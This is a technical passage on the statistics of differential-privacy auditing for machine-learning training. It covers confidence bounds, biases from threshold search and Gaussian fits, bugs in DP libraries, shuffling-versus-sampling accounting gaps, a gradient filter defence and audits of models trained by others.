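The statistical method used to convert an attack's scores into a claim such as "ε is at least 5, with 95% confidence" can affect the reported bound as much as the choice of canary does. Using too few runs lowers the bound, while two common shortcuts usually raise it, sometimes further than the data support.

### The number of runs caps the result

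Suppose an attack classifies every model correctly, with 1,000 models on each side. The true error rates could still be above zero, because an error that happens once in several thousand runs will usually not turn up in 1,000. Most auditors allow for this with the Clopper–Pearson limit, the highest error rate that would still produce so few errors at least 5% of the time. With no errors in n runs, it is

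1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For n = 1,000, the limit is 0.3%, and the direct formula gives ε ≥ ln(0.997/0.003), or about 5.8. No attack can give a higher lower bound with this formula and this many models.

Even 5.8 is slightly too high for an overall confidence of 95%. The auditor needs the limits on both error rates to hold, and if each holds with 95% confidence, both hold only about 90% of the time. Raising the confidence of each limit to 97.5% lowers the cap to 5.6.

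| Models on each side | Cap on ε, each limit at 95% | Cap on ε, both limits jointly at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 2,500 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

Certifying ε = 8 would take about 8,900 models on each side, or 11,000 at a joint confidence of 95%. Each additional unit of ε multiplies the number of models needed by 2.7.

Real attacks make errors, so they fall well short of the cap. If the true curve is Gaussian with μ = 1, then ε is 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but the best possible attack with 1,000 models on each side would certify only about 1.4 by the direct formula. Rare successes are especially hard to turn into a lower bound. Modi and colleagues give the example of an attack that detects the canary 11 times and raises one false alarm. The ε estimated from the raw counts is about 2.4, but the corrected bound is zero, whether the auditor trained 200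 models on each side or 10,000.

These limits matter more for the last iterate than for the full trajectory. The 2023 gradient audit by Nasr's team needed only two training runs because it scored every update, while an auditor of the final weights gets one score per run. Cebere and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours for their CIFAR-10 audits, although the networks were small and the shortest runs had only 250 updates. With 2,500 models on each side, the direct formula could not have given them a lower bound above 6.5. They reported bounds near 24, and the part above 6.5 comes from assuming a Gaussian trade-off curve. Certifying bounds that high directly would have taken about 100 billion models on each side.

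### When the Gaussian curve misleads

In the example with μ = 1 and 1,000 models on each side, extrapolating the tail with the Gaussian method raises the certified ε from 1.4 to about 3.6.

The assumed tail can contribute far more than that. In one of Modi and colleagues' attacks with inserted gradients, 100 models on each side gave 3.49 by the direct formula and 24.4 by the Gaussian method. The lower figure is the cap for 100 models, so the attack made no errors at all. Those scores could not distinguish an ε of 5 from an ε of 24. (The attack inserts many gradients, so the proven limit for a single record does not apply to it.)

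Modi and colleagues also give two small counterexamples to the Gaussian assumption. In one, the dataset is a single number, 0 or 1. The algorithm includes it with probability ½ and adds standard normal noise, so the output has one of these distributions:

for the dataset 0: N(0, 1)

for the dataset 1: ½ N(0, 1) + ½ N(1, 1)

Half the runs on dataset 1 leave the number out, so every output is at least half as likely under the second distribution as under the first. For two shifted Gaussians, this ratio falls to zero as the output decreases, so no value of μ gives the right curve.

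The other counterexample has no random sampling. The algorithm draws X from a standard normal distribution, independently of the data. If X is positive, it releases the data value plus noise, and otherwise it releases only noise. If an observer sees only this output and not X, the output's distribution is the same mixture as before. Hiding an intermediate result can therefore break the Gaussian form even when every step adds Gaussian noise.

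Fitting a Gaussian can make the reported ε too low or too high. In the linear-loss example with 100 steps, q = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the last-iterate ε is about 1.3 at δ = 10⁻⁶, but fitting μ in the middle of the curve gives only about 0.8. The fit is too low because some runs use the canary three or four times, although the average is once, and those runs make the tail heavier than a Gaussian's. In the loss landscape that pushes a weight to one side or the other, the Gaussian ε can be far higher than the weight's side alone supports.

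Auditors often defend the method with a central limit theorem, under which the trade-off curve of many composed steps approaches a Gaussian one. Modi and colleagues object that the proof relies on access to the intermediate outputs, which a last-iterate auditor doesn't have. Cebere and colleagues cite the theorem for their sparser schedules, and also plot the observed error rates for a CIFAR-10 network with the canary in every fifth of 1,250 updates. They judge the approximation error negligible. But 2,500 models on each side are too few to estimate false positive rates much below one in 2,500, and if the √k rule holds, the ε for this schedule depends on a false positive rate of about one in 200 million.

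A better argument for the Gaussian curve in that audit is that the score is Gaussian without any limit theorem, because the batches are known and the score uses a weight that real gradients barely affect. This argument doesn't apply to secret random batches or to a score based on the model's loss.

### What the shortcuts do to one set of results

The other shortcut is to try many thresholds and report the highest bound without correcting for the search. Modi and colleagues analysed the same models with and without each shortcut, so their results can be compared directly. The proven ε is 10, and each row uses 400 models. "Split" means that half the models are used to choose the threshold and the other half to compute the bound.

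| Canary | Gaussian, best threshold | Gaussian, split | Direct, best threshold | Direct, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ClipBKD | 2.93 | 1.52 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, mislabelled | 0.47 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| MNIST, ClipBKD | 3.46 | 1.73 | 1.05 | 0 |
| MNIST, altered to fool the model | 3.03 | 1.45 | 1.31 | 0.34 |
| MNIST, mislabelled | 2.45 | 1.58 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

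Only the last column avoids both shortcuts, and it provides almost no information. Even a perfect attack on a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 10 would give an average lower bound of only about 2 in that column, because only 100 models on each side remain for computing the bound. This bound benefits most from more runs. For a blank canary on MNIST, increasing the number of models from 400 to 1,000 raised it from 0.18 to 0.89, while the bound with both shortcuts rose only from 3.71 to 4.01.

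### How choosing the best threshold inflates a bound

A 95% confidence limit is valid for a threshold that the auditor chose without looking at the scores. If the auditor computes a bound at every possible threshold and reports the highest, that bound is likely to come from a threshold where chance reduced the observed errors. The Gaussian method has the same problem, although some authors have argued that taking the maximum is harmless there because every threshold on a Gaussian curve gives the same μ. Dorseuil and colleagues point out that this is true of the real error rates but not of the observed ones. If the real values are all equal, the differences between thresholds are only noise, and taking the maximum favors thresholds where noise raised the result.

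The table shows the effect on simulated scores drawn from N(0, 1) and N(μ, 1), where the true μ is known and the attack is the best possible. It gives the share of 10,000 simulated audits in which the supposed 95% lower bound exceeded the true value. That share should be at most 5%.

| True μ | 100 scores on each side | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 16.4% |
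| 2 | 1.8% | 8.9% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 0% | 3.4% | 15.3% |

With a threshold fixed in advance, the share never exceeded 0.3%. This is far below 5% because the usual calculation adds a full safety margin for each of the two error rates, even though their sampling errors partly cancel. The extra margin offsets the effect of searching for a threshold when there are 100 scores on each side, but not when there are 10,000. In a larger audit, the excess is smaller but more frequent. A slight excess hardly matters when estimating leakage, but an auditor testing whether a developer's ε is false could accuse a correct implementation in nearly one audit out of five.

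Dorseuil and colleagues write in their abstract that earlier audits produce violations "up to four times" too often. That figure is based on a measured violation rate of 19.4%, against 5%, in these simulations. Nobody can measure the rate for audits of real networks, because their true ε is unknown.

### Valid ways to choose a threshold

An auditor can fix the threshold in advance, but a poor choice wastes the experiment. Dorseuil and colleagues compare four methods that use the scores to choose it. The last column applies the direct formula to a perfect result, with no errors among 1,000 models on each side, at 95% overall confidence.

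| Method | Procedure | Cap on ε |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Choose before seeing any scores | 5.6 |
| Data splitting | Choose on half the models, compute the bound on the other half | 4.9 |
| K-fold, five parts | Choose on one part, compute the bound on the other four at 99% confidence, repeat for each part, report the highest | 5.0 |
| Bonferroni, 100 thresholds | List the thresholds in advance and divide the permitted 5% error among them | 4.8 |
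| Simultaneous band | Use one margin that covers every threshold at once | 3.1 |

The simultaneous band comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of scores can differ from the true one at any point. The margin is √(ln(2/γ)/(2n)), where γ is the permitted probability of error. For γ = 5% and n = 1,000, the auditor adds 4.3 percentage points to both error rates at every threshold. This margin makes the direct formula useless, because that formula needs very small error rates. It weakens the Gaussian method's bound only slightly, because an ordinary confidence limit already adds about 3 points in the middle of the curve.

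One-run audits have a similar problem, since auditors try several values for the number of guesses and report the best result. Splitting, K-fold and Bonferroni still work, with canaries in place of models. The simultaneous band does not work, because it requires independent scores and all the canaries share one model.

No method gave the highest bounds everywhere. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest K-fold as a default. They warn that the auditor must choose the method before seeing the scores, because reporting the best of several valid bounds is another search. The same applies to picking the most successful canary or training settings. Modi and colleagues chose their training settings using separate models, which they then discarded.

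### Which tight audits survive?

Dorseuil and colleagues reran six published audits and computed the bounds with and without correction from the same scores. Five of the original audits had searched for the best threshold or number of guesses without correcting for the search. For those five, the best valid bound was between 5% and 93% lower than the uncorrected one. The table shows the two audits of the final weights: the last-layer audit with worst-case initial weights, and the Housing audit with a gradient inserted in a randomly chosen weight at every step. All figures use the Gaussian method and are averaged over 16 repetitions.

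| Audit | Proven ε | Uncorrected | Best valid bound | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 | −74% |
| | 2 | 1.52 | 1.01 | −34% |
| | 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 | −21% |
| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 | −12% |
| Housing | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 | −32% |
| | 4 | 3.31 | 3.01 | −9% |
| | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 | −7% |
| | 12 | 10.57 | 9.86 | −7% |
| | 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 | −5% |

Part of each reduction comes from the valid methods being conservative, rather than from correcting bias. Dorseuil and colleagues acknowledge this and report simulated error rates below 0.5% where 5% would be allowed. However, the table lists whichever valid method did best in each row, so it can understate the reduction for an auditor who chose a method in advance. K-fold, for example, would have given 0.09 instead of 0.16 in the first row.

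The last-layer attack still looks close to perfect after correction. With 500 models on each side and a fixed threshold, the best possible attack would certify lower bounds of roughly 0.2, 2.9 and 8.4 at proven ε values of 1, 4 and 10. The corrected bounds are 0.16, 2.74 and 8.06. The result at ε = 10 therefore still supports the conclusion that one planted record can reveal nearly everything the proof allows. At ε = 1, the uncorrected bound of 0.63 made the audit look fairly tight, but no attack can show that with 500 models on each side.

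On the Housing data, the choice of weight matters more than the correction. At a proven ε of 24, the corrected bound varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with a correction of about 1.1. In their CIFAR-10 audits, Cebere and colleagues also picked thresholds using the scores they reported, to avoid training more models. Their defence, that differential privacy holds against any choice of classifier, is true but doesn't make a confidence limit valid after a search. Nobody has recomputed those audits, but they used the same number of models and the same Gaussian method as the Housing audit, so the correction at ε = 24 is probably also around 5%. Their main conclusion is that hiding the intermediate models does not, in the worst case, protect a record used at every step. This would hold even if the correction were much larger, because the calculation for constant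 gradients proves it exactly.

The full-training audits by Annamalai and De Cristofaro had only 100 models on each side. This matches the simulated case with μ = 2, which corresponds to their proven ε of 10. In that simulation, the uncorrected bound was too high in only 1.8% of trials. So their MNIST result of 6.48 may be a sound 95% bound despite the search, if the Gaussian curve is right. None of the corrections accounts for error in the curve itself.

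The bounds from audits with more visibility also fall. For the 2023 gradient audit, which uses every update, the bound fell from 0.54 to 0.04 at a proven ε of 1 and from 6.83 to 5.38 at a proven ε of 8. The bounds from one-run audits fell by about a third at ε = 1 and about 15% at ε = 8. One audit, by Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, had used data splitting from the start, and K-fold raised its bounds by 16–40%.

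### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

All these methods require the auditor to decide in advance how many models to train, but the number needed depends on the true value of μ, which the auditor doesn't know. If the true value is 1, about 100 models on each side are enough, on average, to reject a claim of μ = 0.5, but rejecting a claim of μ = 0.8 takes about 640.

Ordinary confidence limits are not valid when an auditor tests repeatedly and stops at the first significant result. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues, 2026) simulates analysts who run a test at the 5% level after every new observation when there is no effect. After 200 observations, about 24% of them have wrongly reported an effect, and the share tends to 100% if they continue. The paper's proposed procedure accounts for the repeated tests.

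1. Run the algorithm a small number of times on each dataset, for example 50, and use the outputs to choose a classifier, such as a threshold on the score.
2. Continue with new runs, and update the two observed error rates at regular intervals.
3. Add a margin to both rates. The margin comes from a boundary that random fluctuations have only a small, chosen probability of ever crossing.
4. Stop and report a violation if the adjusted error rates fall below the claimed trade-off curve.

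For a fixed classifier, Kutta and colleagues prove that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is close to the chosen level, and gets closer as the first batch grows. If the classifier's true error rates lie below the claimed curve, the procedure eventually detects the violation. The number of runs it needs is within a logarithmic factor of what an auditor would need if they knew the size of the violation beforehand. Because the test uses a whole trade-off curve, it can also test claims that aren't Gaussian.

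The procedure saves the most training runs when a claim is badly wrong. If the claim is true, the auditor keeps training models until the budget runs out. This makes the procedure less useful for testing the accountant's bound for all iterates, which a correct implementation should not exceed. It is better suited to testing the trade-off curve for a linear loss, because ordinary networks could violate that curve even if the code is correct, and an auditor who found a large violation could stop after relatively few training runs.

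## What may an auditor conclude from a high or a low result?

A valid lower bound above the claimed ε refutes the claim, even if the auditor saw only the final weights, because those weights cannot leak more than the full trajectory that the claim covers. The bound does not show what went wrong. The code may add too little noise, the batches may not match the accounting, or the auditor may have tested a different guarantee from the one the developer gave.

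An audit of only the final weights can also miss large errors. Suppose the auditor knows the batches, the canary enters every 25th step, and the real gradients do not react to it. By the √k rule, the auditor can then get only a fifth of the claimed μ from the final weights if the code is correct. Even if the code added only a quarter of the promised noise, a perfect attack on the final weights would still give a μ below the claim.

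### Errors inside the code

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step tool that looks for errors inside the program instead of attacking its output.

1. It runs the program on a dataset D and records every call to a function that adds noise, including the input, the settings, the output and the state of the random-number generator.
2. It runs the program again on a neighbouring dataset D′, but makes each noise function return the same output as before.
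3. It compares the two runs. The rest of the code has now received identical information, so any difference there means that private data have leaked into it. The inputs to the noise functions may differ, but only by as much as the noise is supposed to hide.

If the auditor doesn't trust a noise function, the tool can run that function many times on both recorded inputs and estimate its privacy loss separately. This takes far less computation than attacking the whole program.

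The team found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. The count is incomplete because they stopped at the first error in each algorithm. The last column of the table is a judgement about what an attack on the output alone could detect.

| Library | Error | Could an attack on the output find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Diffprivlib, linear regression | Sets some of the noise from a feature's lower limit and ignores the upper one, so a lower limit of 0 can mean no noise | Yes, easily |
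| SmartNoise, covariance | Trims outliers, then computes the result from the untrimmed data | Only with an extreme outlier as the canary |
| MOSTLY AI | Spends the privacy budget twice on some columns but counts it once | Only with a nearly tight audit |
| SmartNoise SQL | Omits a logarithm from an accounting formula, which makes the reported privacy loss too high | No, because the leakage stays below the claim |
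| Opacus, DP-SGD | Scales each update by the number of records, which is itself private | Not by looking only for the canary's gradient |

The Opacus error matters most here, because many developers use that library for DP-SGD. Suppose a dataset has 100 records and the code divides each update by exactly q times that number. One extra record then shrinks every update, including its noise, by about 1%. Nobody could detect this in a single direction, but if a model has a million weights and their movement is mostly noise, an attacker could get a μ of about 14 from the overall spread of the final weights. The leak shrinks as the dataset grows.

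Some errors appear only when the auditor plants an unusual canary. Several libraries, including Opacus, mishandled records containing infinite or undefined values. Such values can pass through clipping and spread to the output, so a single record could visibly ruin the final weights. An auditor who planted only mislabelled photographs would miss this error.

The tool needs the source code and control over the program's randomness. If it finds no violations, that result covers only the datasets and code paths it tried. Cebere and colleagues argue that attacks on the output often miss such errors and cannot locate them, but they did not run those attacks on the same libraries, so their study doesn't show how many of the 13 violations an ordinary audit would have caught.

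### A claimed ε of 3 and an audited ε of 12.7

Even code without errors can violate its guarantee if the accounting assumes a different way of choosing batches than the code uses. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2026), studied the practice of shuffling data but reporting the ε for Poisson sampling. They found the largest gap with the settings of a BERT language model fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Its developers reported ε = 3, and the audit gave 12.7.

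The auditors tested a much simpler algorithm, not the BERT model or its final weights. The algorithm adds up single numbers instead of gradients, but it uses the model's noise multiplier of 0.73, its 781 batches per pass and its 50 passes. It releases the noisy sum of every batch, so they see the equivalent of every iterate.

In this test, the canary is +1 and all other records are −1. The neighbouring dataset replaces the canary with a blank worth 0. In each pass, one batch's sum is therefore 2 higher than the others if the canary is present, and 1 higher if it is not. A difference of 2 often stands out among 781 noisy sums, but a difference of 1 is easy to miss.

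The simple algorithm is still a fair test of the claim because DP-SGD with one weight and a linear loss computes the same sums, and a guarantee for DP-SGD has to cover that loss. With shuffled batches and these settings, the guarantee of ε = 3 is false for an observer who sees every iterate.

An auditor who saw only the final weight would not have noticed that the published guarantee was wrong. With a linear loss, that weight contains the sum of all the updates, so batch order does not affect it. The canary contributes 50 to the sum, against noise with a standard deviation of 144. This gives a μ of 0.35 and an ε of about 1.3, well below the claim. A published guarantee can be wrong by a wide margin even if the released model leaks very little.

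Annamalai and colleagues also audited real networks trained for one pass over 10,000 records, again with every update visible. The table gives their results for small images of clothing, shuffled and split into batches of 100.

| What the auditor inserts | Claimed ε = 1 | Claimed ε = 2 | Claimed ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The canary's gradient | Below 1 | Below 2 | Below 4 |
| The canary's gradient, and its opposite in all other batches | 3.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
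| Every gradient | 4.1 | 5.2 | 6.4 |

The accounting was equally wrong in every row, but an auditor who inserted only the canary would have found nothing. The opposing gradients help because they make the canary's batch stand out. With batches of 1,000, even an auditor who used them found only small violations, and only in some settings.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the settings. The simple algorithm showed a substantial gap for about two-thirds of the 101 published configurations tested, but for one CIFAR-10 configuration the audited value was 6.39, only slightly above the claimed 6.24.

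Cutting the data into batches and then shuffling only the order of the batches weakens privacy further. At a claimed ε of 0.1, this mistake raised the audited ε from 0.09 to 1.00. The team found it in 290 public code files for non-private training, compared with about 10,800 that shuffle before batching. They advise developers to avoid shuffling until someone proves tight guarantees for it.

### Replacing a record instead of adding one

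An audited ε can exceed the published one even if nobody made an error, because the two may be for different attacks. Most libraries compute ε for adding or removing a record, which limits how well an attacker can tell whether a person's record was in the data. An attacker who already knows that it was may want to learn its contents, such as a diagnosis used as the label. This attacker has to tell apart two datasets that differ only in the contents of that record.

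Replacing a record can double the signal, because the two versions of the record can push the weights in opposite directions. In the Gaussian model with known batches, doubling the signal doubles μ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, increasing μ from 1 to 2 raises ε from 4.4 to 10.

*Beyond Membership* shows that this can happen with the final model alone. The researchers fine-tuned the last layer of a large image network on 500 CIFAR-10 images and tried to tell which of two records it was trained on. At high sampling rates, their results exceeded the limit for adding or removing a record, even when they used only planted examples. In one version, the two records were the same image with different labels. A text classifier gave similar results. For a network trained from scratch on shopping records, the results exceeded that limit only when the researchers inserted gradients.

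All these results were consistent with the higher limit for replacing a record, so they did not refute the developers' guarantee. A developer who wants to protect labels should compute ε for replacement directly. Doubling the published ε gives a looser limit and is valid only if δ also rises by a factor of 1 + e^ε, which is more than 80 at ε = 4.4.

### A filter that brings audits close to zero

Low results are harder to interpret. Modi and colleagues produced some deliberately with the filter described earlier, which leaves the proven ε unchanged. With blank images as canaries, the filter brought the audited ε close to zero at almost every privacy level for MNIST and for a larger CIFAR-10 network.

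A record's score is the largest entry in its gradient. Once the filter drops a record, that record contributes a zero gradient for the rest of training. Ranking records within their own class keeps the filter from mostly dropping records from classes whose gradients are naturally large.

Filtering could have weakened the guarantee, because one person's record can affect whether the filter drops another's. But Modi and colleagues prove that neighbouring datasets still differ in only one record after filtering. For example, if one dataset has records with scores of 9, 7 and 4, and its neighbour also has a record with a score of 8, dropping the two highest-scoring records from each leaves 4 in the first, and 7 and 4 in the second.

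They then prove that composition still holds if the algorithm filters the data between steps, as long as neighbouring datasets remain neighbours. The filter may use the earlier models, because composition already treats them as known, but it may not use other records directly. If it compared each record with the average gradient, adding one record could change every record's score, and the two filtered datasets could differ in many records.

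The filter usually costs little accuracy. The table gives test accuracy at a proven ε of 10.

| Data and network | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 71.4% | 70.7% |
| Shopping records | 87.7% | 83.1% |

The shopping result is an outlier. In the other 24 comparisons, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. On MNIST, however, even a small drop means about 50% more errors.

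### Attacks designed to beat the filter

Modi and colleagues tried to design an image that the filter would keep. They adjusted its pixels to make the initial model more likely to predict the chosen wrong label, and added a penalty whenever the filter caught the image. Without the penalty, the filter removed the image after an average of about 6 passes out of 100. The most effective penalty delayed removal to about 17 passes.

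The new image was also a weaker canary. Without the filter, its audited ε was 1.96, compared with 2.45 for the original image. With the filter, its audited ε was 0, compared with 0.65. The design goal may explain this, because an image that already fits its label produces a small gradient and has little effect on training. A better attack would optimise the canary's effect on the final model, but that requires differentiating through the whole training run.

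Attacks with inserted gradients were more successful. In one, the auditor inserted 500 identical gradients just small enough to escape the filter, and the audited ε was 27.26 both with and without the filter. This is almost exactly what the Gaussian method gives if an attack makes no errors on 200 models with the canaries and 200 without. Both results had therefore reached the highest value the method can give with that many models, so their equality doesn't show that the filter had no effect.

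The filter can even increase leakage. Modi and colleagues inserted 500 gradients of size 1 and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled, and set the filter to remove only the larger ones. The audited ε, which here covers hundreds of records together, rose from 4.43 to 27.26. The auditor needed to know the filter's settings, and Modi and colleagues could not reproduce the attack with real inputs.

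### Did leakage fall, or did the audits stop detecting it?

Leakage probably did fall for the planted images. If the filter drops an image after 6 of 100 passes, its μ in the final weights falls to 6% of the original value in the Gaussian model. For an auditor who had every iterate and knew the batches, μ would fall only to about 24%, because it would be proportional to the square root of the number of uses. The near-zero results therefore depend partly on hiding the intermediate models. They are also imprecise, because with 200 models on each side, even a perfect attack could easily give a bound of zero when the true μ is 0.2 (equivalent to an ε of about 0.7).

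The worst case for inserted gradients has probably changed much less. A gradient of length C spread evenly over a million weights has no entry larger than C/1,000, so a filter that looks for large entries would probably keep it. In the Gaussian model, that gradient is as easy to detect as one concentrated in a single weight. It is unknown whether a real image could produce such a gradient throughout training.

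The model may memorise some ordinary-looking records that the filter keeps. A low result from an audit that uses unusual canaries is weak evidence about such records, and the filter weakens that evidence further by removing the kind of record that auditors usually plant.

Modi and colleagues propose that designers try to lower the audited ε as well as the proven one. In their view, a decade of research has not produced a better trade-off between proven privacy and accuracy than DP-SGD's, and useful accuracy often requires a proven ε too large to guarantee much privacy. An audit can also model the access that attackers really have.

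They also hope that auditors will develop stronger attacks and that designers will respond with better algorithms. If an algorithm kept resisting those attacks, theorists would have a reason to look for a proof.

HAMP, an earlier defence, shows the risk of this approach. It hides how confident a model is in its predictions, but an attack that used only the predicted labels still detected 28.5% of mislabelled canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The same attack detected 0.95% against the filter. Neither defence included differential privacy in this test. The filter therefore does more than hide the signal from one type of attack.

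The filter is also safer to try than most such defences because it has a proven bound. If a new attack shows that the low audits were misleading, the proven ε of 10 still holds. A developer could reasonably use the filter as an extra precaution, but should not reduce the noise because the audited ε is low.

### Auditing a model that somebody else has trained

Someone who downloads a finished model cannot retrain it or plant canaries. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Even and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing examples known to be in the training data with examples known to be absent. The auditor uses the model to guess which are which, and converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on leakage.

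In an ordinary one-run audit, the auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training data, so the included and excluded canaries differ only by chance. Here the two groups may differ for other reasons. Cebere and colleagues give the example of books published before 2020 as members and books published after 2023 as non-members. Vocabulary and topics alone could separate these groups even if the training data had no effect on the model, and an auditor who overlooked this would report a leak where none exists.

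To correct for such differences, the auditor estimates each example's propensity score, the probability that an example with those features is a member. This correction can greatly lower the bound on ε. In the earlier one-run example, 90 correct guesses out of 100 gave ε ≥ 1.6 at 95% confidence. Suppose someone could guess correctly 80% of the time from the text alone. By Bayes' rule, the model can multiply the odds of a correct guess by at most e^ε, so the same 90 correct guesses give a lower bound of only about 0.2. If the true figure could be 84%, they give no positive lower bound on ε.

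The paper offers two corrections. The first treats the difference between the groups as a separate leak that composes with the model's own. For Gaussian leaks, the squares of the μ values add. If an attack shows a total μ of at least 1, and the difference between the groups accounts for at most 0.8, the model must account for at least 0.6. This correction can be too cautious because it deducts the whole difference even if the attack didn't use it. The second adjusts the guess for each example to remove confidence that comes from the example's features rather than from the model.

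Cebere and colleagues tested these methods on a simple noisy sum, on CIFAR-10 with synthetic images as non-members, and on the language model GPT-2 with generated text as non-members. They report that ignoring the difference between the groups can give invalid bounds, while the corrected bounds remained valid. The corrected audits still detected some leakage in the image and text models, and the conclusions held across several ways of estimating the propensity scores. The methods work only if the two groups overlap enough. If every member is clearly older than every non-member, an auditor cannot separate the model's contribution from the effect of age.

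An outsider with only the final weights therefore still needs

- examples that were definitely in the training data, such as documents from a source that the developer has named,
- similar examples that were definitely not, ideally from a random test set that the developer held back,
- propensity scores estimated without the audited model, with an allowance for error in those estimates.

A random test set would largely solve the problem, because it has the same distribution as the training data. Without one, the outsider can use newer or synthetic documents, but both may differ from the training data in ways that are hard to measure.

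Even with good data, a low result would be weak evidence of privacy, because the known members are usually ordinary records. Ordinary records gave very low bounds in the one-run audits described earlier, even though those auditors controlled which records went into training.

To test a published ε, the outsider must also know exactly what the guarantee protects. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence of tokens, not a whole document, so the outsider would need to know how Google cut the training text into sequences.
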